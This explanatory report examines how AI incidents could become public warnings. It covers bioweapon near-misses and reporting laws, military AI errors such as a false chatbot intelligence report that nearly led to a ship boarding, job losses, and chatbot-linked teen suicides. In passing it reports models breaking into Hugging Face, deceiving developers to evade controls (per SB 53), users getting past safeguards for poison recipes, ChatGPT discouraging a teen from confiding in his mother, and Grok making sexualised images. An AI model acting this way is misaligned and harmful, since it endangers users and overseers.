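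*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) reports that 68 people died within six weeks at Sverdlovsk. The American government voiced its suspicions within a year, but the leak came from a military site and the Soviet authorities kept blaming tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found that explanation plausible in the 1980s, but later led the team that disproved it in a study published in 1994.

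Aum's release is the only near-miss of the three, and nobody recognised it as one at the time. Neighbours complained about the smell and officials came to look, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. In March 1995 the cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. The earlier release was explained publicly only as a result of the investigation into the subway attack.

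Laboratories can now identify a pathogen much faster, but finding the person responsible may still be slow. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, the FBI took almost seven years to name the man it considered responsible, and for part of that time it focused on the wrong scientist. We only know about cases that eventually came out, so the typical delay could be longer.

A year's delay matters more with AI because models change quickly. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but it can't say the same of its current ones. By the time the public heard about a near-miss, the model involved might be several generations old.

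### What companies have to report

Current rules wouldn't require a company to report most foiled plots. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

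- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

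Only the last doesn't require harm, and it covers the model's behavior rather than its user's plans. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

SB 53's reporting duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. Reporting incidents that involve models below that threshold is voluntary.

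The public wouldn't see the reports. Companies submit them confidentially, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains, and the law exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027, Cal OES, the state's Office of Emergency Services, must produce a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor, but it has to anonymise and combine the information. It must also leave out anything that would compromise public safety or national security, which could easily include the most interesting part of a biological case.

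The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident almost always requires harm, as Gomez and colleagues point out. Reports should include data on near-misses only when it is connected to a serious incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

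The reports go to regulators. The code asks companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only when this is needed to reduce risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). An American bill from June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would go further by requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents within seven days. The authorities would be informed and, in the worst cases, so would congressional leaders.

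Incident reporting rules are stricter in other dangerous industries. Ortega found that the American rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research all cover near-misses or early signs of harm. He proposes that AI companies write down why a frontier system doesn't threaten national security before they release it, then report within 24 hours any event that weakens that argument. They would then have to report that a user got past a model's safeguards, even if the police arrested him before he hurt anyone.

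### A plot in which nobody could confirm AI's role

Gomez and her colleagues tested how well eight criteria would identify AI incidents that need an international response. They applied the criteria to ten cases, including an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, that Indian authorities had broken up. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. They rated the case "discard", meaning that it needed no international response.

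The third criterion calls for immediate escalation if an AI system has helped with a biological weapon, even if no one has been hurt. But the first criterion is whether AI was a cause at all, so investigators have to establish its role before the case can be escalated. Early in a case, they may not have the suspect's phone, let alone a company's records.

The first question is still reasonable, because without it every plot by someone who owned a phone might count as an AI incident. Putting cases where AI's role is unknown in a middle category would probably work better than dropping them. The test was small, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

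They also found that AI developers are usually the first to see signs of danger but have the least incentive to report them. The police can find out whether a suspect had dangerous materials, but they may never learn about the suspect's conversations with the AI.

### How likely a near-miss is

The best experiment so far suggests that AI gave novices little practical help in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks either with access to AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

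Those percentages represent four people and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have helped a lot or hindered people. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and can't show what today's much stronger models would do, or how much they would help a trained scientist.

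Developers' own ratings have become more worrying. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution. It has since treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching its lower threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds. OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

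These ratings are limited because companies grade their own products and sometimes assume the worst because they can't rule it out. Testing a model alone can also miss what it could do with specialised biological software, as Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

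Experts and companies also disagree about how much a dangerous-looking answer matters. Anthropic's Alex Sanderford said there was an enormous difference between plausible text and what someone would need to act on it, according to Futurism. The same article cites a 2025 report in which the research organisation RAND found that even models from 2024 could meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development.

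However, a near-miss only requires someone to attempt an attack, so one could happen even if AI isn't good at biology. If chatbots make people confident enough to try without giving them the skill to succeed, there could be many near-misses and few attacks. The requests to ChatGPT and Anthropic's five cases make it fairly likely that some people have already tried, though none proves it.

### If there were a real outbreak

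Everyone would know about a serious outbreak, but they might never learn whether AI had played a part. Scientists would first have to show that the disease wasn't natural, and they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. They would then have to find the people responsible and work out how those people had used AI, because the pathogen's genome wouldn't show it.

The best evidence would probably be in an AI company's records, but the company might not have kept them, especially if its filters had not flagged the conversation as dangerous. It would also have a strong reason not to look. Someone careful could spread the work over several accounts and companies, or run an open-weight model on their own computer, which would leave the developer with no record.

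People might blame AI anyway, but rumours about AI would compete with others about laboratories and foreign governments, like those that spread during the pandemic. Governments would find it hard to base a policy on such rumours.

An outbreak could also make AI more popular. Researchers would use it to look for vaccines and treatments, and health agencies to track the disease. If AI helped, slowing its development would seem perverse to many people, even if a chatbot had contributed to the outbreak. Governments would also be busy with the sick, while AI companies could largely carry on as before.

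### How a near-miss could become public

The strongest reason to expect at least one public near-miss is that secrets like this are hard to keep when hundreds of people know them. The ChatGPT story came out even though OpenAI hadn't reported the users to anyone. SB 53 now also protects employees who report certain dangers. The Indian plot became public because the authorities announced it.

Police can also reveal AI's role quickly when there is no trial to jeopardize. On 1 January 2025, a soldier blew up a truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and died. Within a week, police announced that he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. The news drew attention for a few days, but most of the coverage was about the soldier, the truck and the hotel.

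A prosecution for a biological plot would probably make a stronger impression, partly because people already dread disease. Prosecutors could read out the defendant's questions and the chatbot's answers, with dates and the name of the model, so jurors and reporters could see whether the chatbot had refused, hedged or helped. Few other types of warning shot would be as easy to attribute to AI. The defence would argue, perhaps correctly, that the same information was in a library.

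The attention an incident gets would also depend on other news at the time. The *Wall Street Journal* published its investigation on 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's report competed with Coxon's resignation. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) covered the report the day it came out, but a named insider's warning is a simpler story than five anonymous research projects.

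If a case did hold the public's attention, politicians would have a remedy ready. AI industry leaders have already asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, according to CybersecAsia. These checks would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. They would also let AI companies support a serious response to the danger without slowing down their own work.

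## Military accidents involving AI

In the first half of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces bombed a school, and critics blamed AI within days. They also nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, but the public didn't hear about that for months.

People ordered the strike on the school, and the argument was over whether AI analysis had misled them. In the ship incident, a false AI report almost caused a clash between two nuclear powers, though nobody fired a shot. Neither case involved a weapon picking the wrong target by itself and firing, which is the accident people usually imagine. The differences matter for attribution because investigators have to answer different questions. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, they have to find out whether a person was steering it. When a commander ordered the strike, they have to work out whether he or she would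 have done so without AI. A false report that someone catches in time may not lead to a public investigation.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military had used AI for the report, which was false and led to a close call (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September).

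An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This second step may have been more dangerous, because the report looked like any other and its readers had no obvious reason to suspect that its main claim came from a chatbot.

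U.S. commanders prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an AI mistake, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the report and found the error. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

All of this comes from four anonymous sources, and only some of them described the aircraft and the boarding party. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon didn't answer its questions. According to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender wrote in the *Guardian* on 1 October that other major outlets still hadn't verified the story.

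One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. In a similar case in 1993, American intelligence wrongly claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found nothing. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been riskier, so the source could still be right. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this sort of mistake without chatbots.

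The public learned of the 2026 near-miss three to six months later, and only through leaks. That is fairly quick for a scare between nuclear powers. A Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missiles in 1983, and the public didn't find out until the 1990s.

CNN's story alarmed people who follow the military, but they disagreed about what had gone wrong. Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’* (2026) collected some of the first reactions. Patty Nieberg, a reporter who covers the armed forces, worried about people "too lazy to check" what an AI had made up. Travis Akers, a retired Navy intelligence officer, called it incompetence at the Pentagon. In *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, Ornedo (2026) blamed Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's policy. The story competed for attention with Donald Trump's announcement the same day that he would bar CNN's reporters from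 the White House.

Gebru and Bender complained that the near-miss hadn't led lawmakers to call for regulation, as "rogue AI" had. They think talk of superintelligence distracts policymakers from unreliable AI already in use. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such effect among ordinary readers, though they didn't test politicians. A simpler explanation is that Congress had much more information about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had admitted it and named the victim, whereas the Pentagon said nothing and the ship's crew may never have known about the plan to board.

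In Slovic's terms, the near-miss should have had a high signal value. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common rules for catching them. The ship's case may therefore be one of many, most of which nobody outside the military will hear about.

### The school in Minab

The attack that opened the war, in late February 2026, included a missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*. Particle News' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* puts the total death toll at about 175 to 180, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

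Unlike the ship incident, the strike had victims, a place to photograph and worldwide coverage within days, but it had no clear link to AI.

People had understandable reasons to suspect an AI accident. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that Trump had launched the attack with the help of Anthropic's tools hours after declaring that the government would stop using them. The ban arose from a dispute over military AI. According to Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* (2026), the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had refused to remove its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The military's main targeting platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, used Anthropic's Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

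In the second week of March, more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the military had relied on AI in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets but that humans had approved the strike. Neither the letter nor Cooper's statement established whether AI played any part in the strike on the school.

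On 18 March, two publications disagreed about whether AI was to blame for the deadly school strike in Iran. The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor of AI incidents, blamed an AI targeting error in its title. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They said the compound had probably been on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets.

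Later reporting supports Albergotti's sources. The school building had once been an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool, but nobody had linked the tool to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

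AI may still have contributed, because faster targeting leaves less time to check each target. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, 1,000 targets need about 42 people working eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 need more than 200. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI programme, said in 2026 that even in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. But nobody has shown that reviewers missed the school because they were rushed, and they had also missed it in the years before the war.

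The military could settle some of this by publishing its findings. One central question, according to Air Force Times, was whether a human had verified the target. In mid-September, more than six months after the strike, the military was still saying little about its investigation, as the magazine Reason noted.

Some people concluded from the strike that the military needed more AI. Targeting experts suggested that software could automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Albergotti similarly argued that a simple internet search might have prevented the disaster. The Pentagon announced a new programme for AI agents after the *Los Angeles Times* investigation.

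An automatic check of this kind probably would have identified the school, because it was in Iranian business listings. But the most direct fix was to connect the analyst's tool to the target database, and that doesn't require AI. Shanahan put the responsibility on commanders and said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence.

### A drone in Libya

The best-known claim that a weapon chose its own human target comes from a March 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts. The panel described fighting in Libya a year earlier, in which government forces used drones against retreating soldiers. The weapons it listed included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data connection to their operator.

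Journalists noticed the passage in late May, and news outlets around the world ran headlines saying that a drone might have killed people on its own for the first time. But the panel hadn't said that the Kargu-2 was in autonomous mode in that battle, or that it had killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to select the target.

Nobody has established whether the drone was operating autonomously, and perhaps nobody can. An autonomous drone and a remote-controlled one can look identical from the ground. The difference may be a software setting, and the drone blows itself up when it attacks. The army that launched it might have records but has little reason to share them.

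An older case was much easier for investigators to explain because the weapons and the victims belonged to the same alliance. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down a British jet and an American one, relying on a system that had misidentified both as enemy missiles. Three airmen died. Few people outside the military remember the case, and the software was very different from modern AI.

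### Israel's targeting systems

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. According to the officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army denied that AI identified militants and described the system as a database analysts used to cross-check other intelligence. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

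"Accident" may not be the right word when a military AI system kills people by mistake. If commanders use a system knowing its error rate, they have in effect decided how many mistakes to accept. People horrified by the deaths can then reasonably blame the commanders.

Abraham and Rachel Szor returned to the subject with the documentary *NAZA*, which opened at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. In the film, intelligence officers describe using AI to track and kill Palestinians, including civilians. The army denies the allegations and has begun investigating leaked classified material. Reason's article on the film blames governments and treats AI as a tool that lets them do what they already wanted. Most people who already had strong views about the war in Gaza probably saw Lavender as further support for them, much as Americans saw the Minnesota water attacks as a story about Iran.

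### How autonomy became ordinary in Ukraine

People get used to military AI before anything goes wrong with it, which makes military accidents less effective as warnings. These cases show that lateness is a less serious problem, since the Libyan report appeared before ChatGPT existed.

Ukraine is the clearest example of weapons becoming autonomous gradually. At first, pilots steered most small attack drones by radio. When both armies learned to jam the signal, engineers added software that could keep a drone on a target its pilot had chosen. By September 2026, both sides were introducing drones that choose targets themselves when they lose contact with their pilots. Each change was a small improvement on a weapon in use, so there was no single day on which the public learned that machines were choosing whom to attack.

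The same has happened with ground robots. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only robots and drones. The following summer, another brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots. People controlled these robots remotely, but ten years earlier either story might have been front-page news everywhere. Birkland's focusing events are rare, and by the time an autonomous drone in Ukraine kills the wrong person, people may struggle to distinguish that death from thousands of others.

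### Commanders and rivals

American doctrine makes commanders responsible for deciding whether to strike a target. This is a sensible rule, but it means there is nearly always a person to blame. Someone who approved 1,000 targets in a day has much the same legal responsibility as someone who approved ten. After an accident, the military can discipline the commander without changing the system that produced the targets.

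Critics can blame the manufacturer instead, as many did with Anthropic after the school strike. That seems unlikely to slow military AI much either, since the Pentagon found another supplier when Anthropic insisted on its limits.

Fear of falling behind makes restraint harder still. In January 2026 Hegseth released a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI, promising to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials argue that the United States can't risk lagging behind in case it has to fight China, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). People make the same argument about AI development in general. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for the country to slow down, people in the Trump administration and elsewhere responded by asking about China because they feared losing a lead that they put at about six months, The Philadelphia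 Inquirer (2026) reported in August.

Rivals do use the technology. Schuler describes an Iran-linked user who had Claude help build software for tracking American naval forces. After an accident, an officer could cite that case to argue that the military needs better AI. But the ship incident is a good argument against haste, since boarding the ship by mistake could have started a war.

### Armed machines and civilians

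Images could overcome some of these obstacles. People would understand a video of an armed robot approaching a family in the street without the explanation that a database error requires. The danger it shows would also rate high on dread.

San Francisco offers some evidence that the idea of lethal robots alone can cause a backlash. In November 2022, the city's supervisors voted to let police use robots for lethal force in extreme situations. They reversed the decision a week later after protests and national coverage, even though no police robot had hurt anyone in the city.

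Albergotti also expects people to judge deaths caused by automation more harshly than those caused by humans, even if automated weapons make fewer mistakes overall. He compares these weapons to self-driving cars, since Uber and Cruise each had a bad accident that helped end its programme. But those companies needed public trust and permission to use the roads, and an army fighting abroad depends much less on either.

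Frightening images have also failed to turn people against AI. Since 2024, Russian drone pilots have hunted civilians in the Ukrainian city of Kherson and posted videos of the attacks online. A United Nations commission concluded in 2025 that the attacks were crimes against humanity. People rightly blamed Russia, because its soldiers were steering the drones. Viewers can't tell from a video whether a machine is acting alone, and an army accused of a crime might prefer to blame a software fault.

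The image would therefore have to come with proof that nobody was in control. Without it, the story could be discredited, like the 2023 story about an American drone that attacked its own operator. That attack was a colonel's thought experiment, according to Tech Newsday's *U.S. Air Force denies AI drone incident*. A court in a country at peace might get such proof by demanding the machine's records.

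### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that restricts particularly harmful conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none was in force by December of that year.

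In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. Even if the group succeeded, the members would still have to negotiate a treaty based on those elements. In late 2025 more than 150 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

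No incident clearly influenced these talks. The previous review conference, in December 2021, came about six months after the headlines about Libya, but its members couldn't agree to start negotiating a treaty. Governments set the 2026 deadline more than two years before the incidents involving the school and the ship, so it can't have been a response to either.

A treaty might not have prevented either incident. The experts have concentrated on weapons that can select and attack a target without further human involvement. At Minab, by the military's account, people approved the target, and the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese cargo wasn't a weapon. A treaty that covered the cargo error would need rules on how intelligence analysts check their work, and few governments would let a rival inspect those checks.

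## Slow harms such as job loss

Slow harms don't happen on a single date, and most of the time they give newspapers nothing to report. For example, a company might let a chatbot answer a few more calls each month, or a teenager might confide in one for half a year. Such harms fail Birkland's test for a focusing event because they aren't sudden, but they may still have some of the effect of a warning shot. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll from January 2026, six months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, in which 59% already thought AI was moving too quickly. In another poll in late September, 64% of adults said the same. The polls differ too much to measure a change, but most of the unease seems to have come before the summer's incidents.

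### How a slow harm becomes an event

A slow harm becomes news when a specific event draws attention to it. An employer can announce a mass layoff and blame AI, a statistical office can publish an alarming number, or a court can hold a company responsible. Often one victim, named and photographed, comes to represent the others affected.

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about self-harm and depression on social media. Many other children had seen similar posts, and researchers disagreed about how much harm they did. In September 2022, almost five years after Molly's death, a coroner concluded that the material had contributed to it. Parliament was already considering a bill to regulate online platforms, which her father campaigned for, and it became law in October 2023.

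Simon MacDougall, who introduced the panel that Bracy reported on, said the biggest event isn't always the one that leads to new rules. He thought timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine all mattered.

Statistics can become news events much faster, though they often lose detail. In November 2026 the household goods maker Procter & Gamble said it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, totals such announcements every month. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the November total at 75,321 job cuts, up 71% from October. *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) reported that employers attributed 28% of them to AI. It also said employers had "shed" all these jobs during the month, although the total counted announced cuts.

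Many of those people are still at work. Ohio had more announced cuts than any other state, and consumer products more than any other industry, so Procter & Gamble's four-year plan probably makes up a large part of the total. Cuts blamed on AI were more than 16 times October's, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). A monthly figure that jumps this much mostly depends on which companies happen to make announcements.

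### What has happened to jobs

Call centres are the clearest case of a whole occupation shrinking. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, puts worldwide employment at 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show employment lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then they have stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing.

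A fall of 5.3% over two and a half years is about 2% a year, which is slow enough for many companies to manage by not replacing people who leave. Half of the workers who move on end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, but none of this leads to public protests.

In the Philippines, which has one of the world's largest call centre industries, employment is still growing. Contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This is compatible with Revelio's finding, because the worldwide decline started in rich countries and the Philippine figure includes other kinds of work. AI may even have helped the Philippines. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can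 trade labour more easily when software makes language less of a barrier. If so, someone in Ohio could lose a job because AI made it easier to hire someone in Manila, and would probably blame offshoring rather than AI.

Research on young workers is more worrying but more disputed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of Americans up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while in the other occupations it had grown by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and the gap for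 young workers exists mainly because companies are hiring fewer of them.

The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the gap predates ChatGPT, it shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the payroll records than in national surveys. But it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them, which is hard to explain by high interest rates or remote work.

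If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, graduate unemployment should have risen in the summer of 2026. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no statistically significant increase in the government's monthly household survey, even when they added people who wanted a job but weren't searching for one. They compared June, July and August with the same months in earlier years, because unemployment among new graduates always rises in summer.

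Both results can be right if graduates who miss out on an office career take other jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) ranked college majors by how exposed their graduates' usual occupations were to AI. It found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13% for graduates with the most exposed majors, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. However, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years and is lower than after the 2008 financial crisis. The institute doesn't think AI is behind the weak job market for graduates.

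AI has probably made some office careers harder to start without causing mass unemployment. This is close to what happens to programmers in Laine's scenario. The harm is difficult to protest because someone who applies for 80 jobs and gets none can't know which companies would have hired another graduate three years earlier.

### Why companies' explanations are weak evidence

Employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Challenger, up 160% from the same period in 2025. Total announced cuts fell by 41%, mainly because government cuts had been so large the year before. But Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that Challenger only records the reasons employers give. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, told the magazine that she did not see evidence in the data that AI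 was replacing workers en masse.

Employers can have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs or to hide it. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic, or whose sales are falling, can make a layoff sound like progress by saying that software now does the work. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies and so has his own reason to play down job losses, has called AI a convenient excuse for downsizing. A company that fears angry customers or regulators might prefer not to mention AI. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that give notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a reason, and in the first few months none said yes.

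Surveys of workers also give an uncertain count. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, conducted for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in which about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. That 3% is about 38 people, but across the American workforce it would mean roughly five million lost jobs. Challenger has counted 214,218 cuts blamed on AI since 2023, less than a twentieth as many. Workers have to guess at their employers' motives, and Challenger misses layoffs that nobody announces, so the true number could be far from both.

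People already worry about losing their jobs to AI. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) describes a survey in which respondents heard an AI executive warn that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. Of those respondents, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to replacing workers with AI. Fear of job loss can therefore affect politics before many people lose their jobs, but so can fear of extinction.

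### Deaths linked to chatbots

Harm to a chatbot's users can be just as diffuse, but lawsuits have drawn public attention to some cases. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Their complaint quotes conversations in which ChatGPT discussed suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to get help.

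Politicians reacted quickly. Within three weeks of the Raine lawsuit, both families had testified before a Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven companies. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law also requires the chatbots to regularly remind children to take a break, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case.

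By comparison, the AI Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in, had not become law more than four months after they introduced it. The comparison is somewhat biased towards slow harms, because state legislatures usually move faster than Congress and California's chatbot bill predated the Raine lawsuit. California also passed SB 53, its law on the most capable models, that same autumn, though no disaster had prompted it.

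The cases attracted so much attention partly because the conversations were saved, so parents and judges could read what the chatbot had told the child. Attributing harm to a chatbot is much harder for the millions of other users, and a lawsuit about one boy doesn't show how many other children the chatbot harmed or helped. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute told Bracy's panel that whistleblowers and internal studies had eventually provided the evidence on social media, but that conversations between one person and one chatbot would be harder to study.

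Unlike job losses, these deaths also raise the question of whether companies can control their AI systems. OpenAI didn't want ChatGPT to discuss suicide in this way, and it acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A company that can't predict how its chatbot will treat a distressed teenager might also struggle to predict what a much more capable system will do. But the laws that followed are about children, warnings and crisis procedures, and legislators could pass all of them without considering what these deaths might imply about more capable systems.

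### The Grok images

For a few weeks around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok often did. It posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children, according to figures in Slingshot's survey. Each image harmed someone, but the episode drew wide attention when researchers and journalists counted the images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations, and X restricted the feature.

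Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 Americans about the episode in late March and early April and published the results in May. The largest group, 34%, expressed outrage or disgust, and the answers were more viscerally negative than on any other subject in the survey. Another 13% said they hadn't heard of it, but the true share may be higher. The question described the episode before asking how people felt, so someone who had just learned of it could simply call it disgusting.

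The images probably reached more of the public than the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of. The images were also easy to understand and to attribute to AI. Yet many people directed their anger at Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, and the obvious remedy was to stop one chatbot from making such images. Slingshot found that people's opinions of Grok depended mostly on how they already felt about Musk.

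### Jobs, bills and children in the midterms

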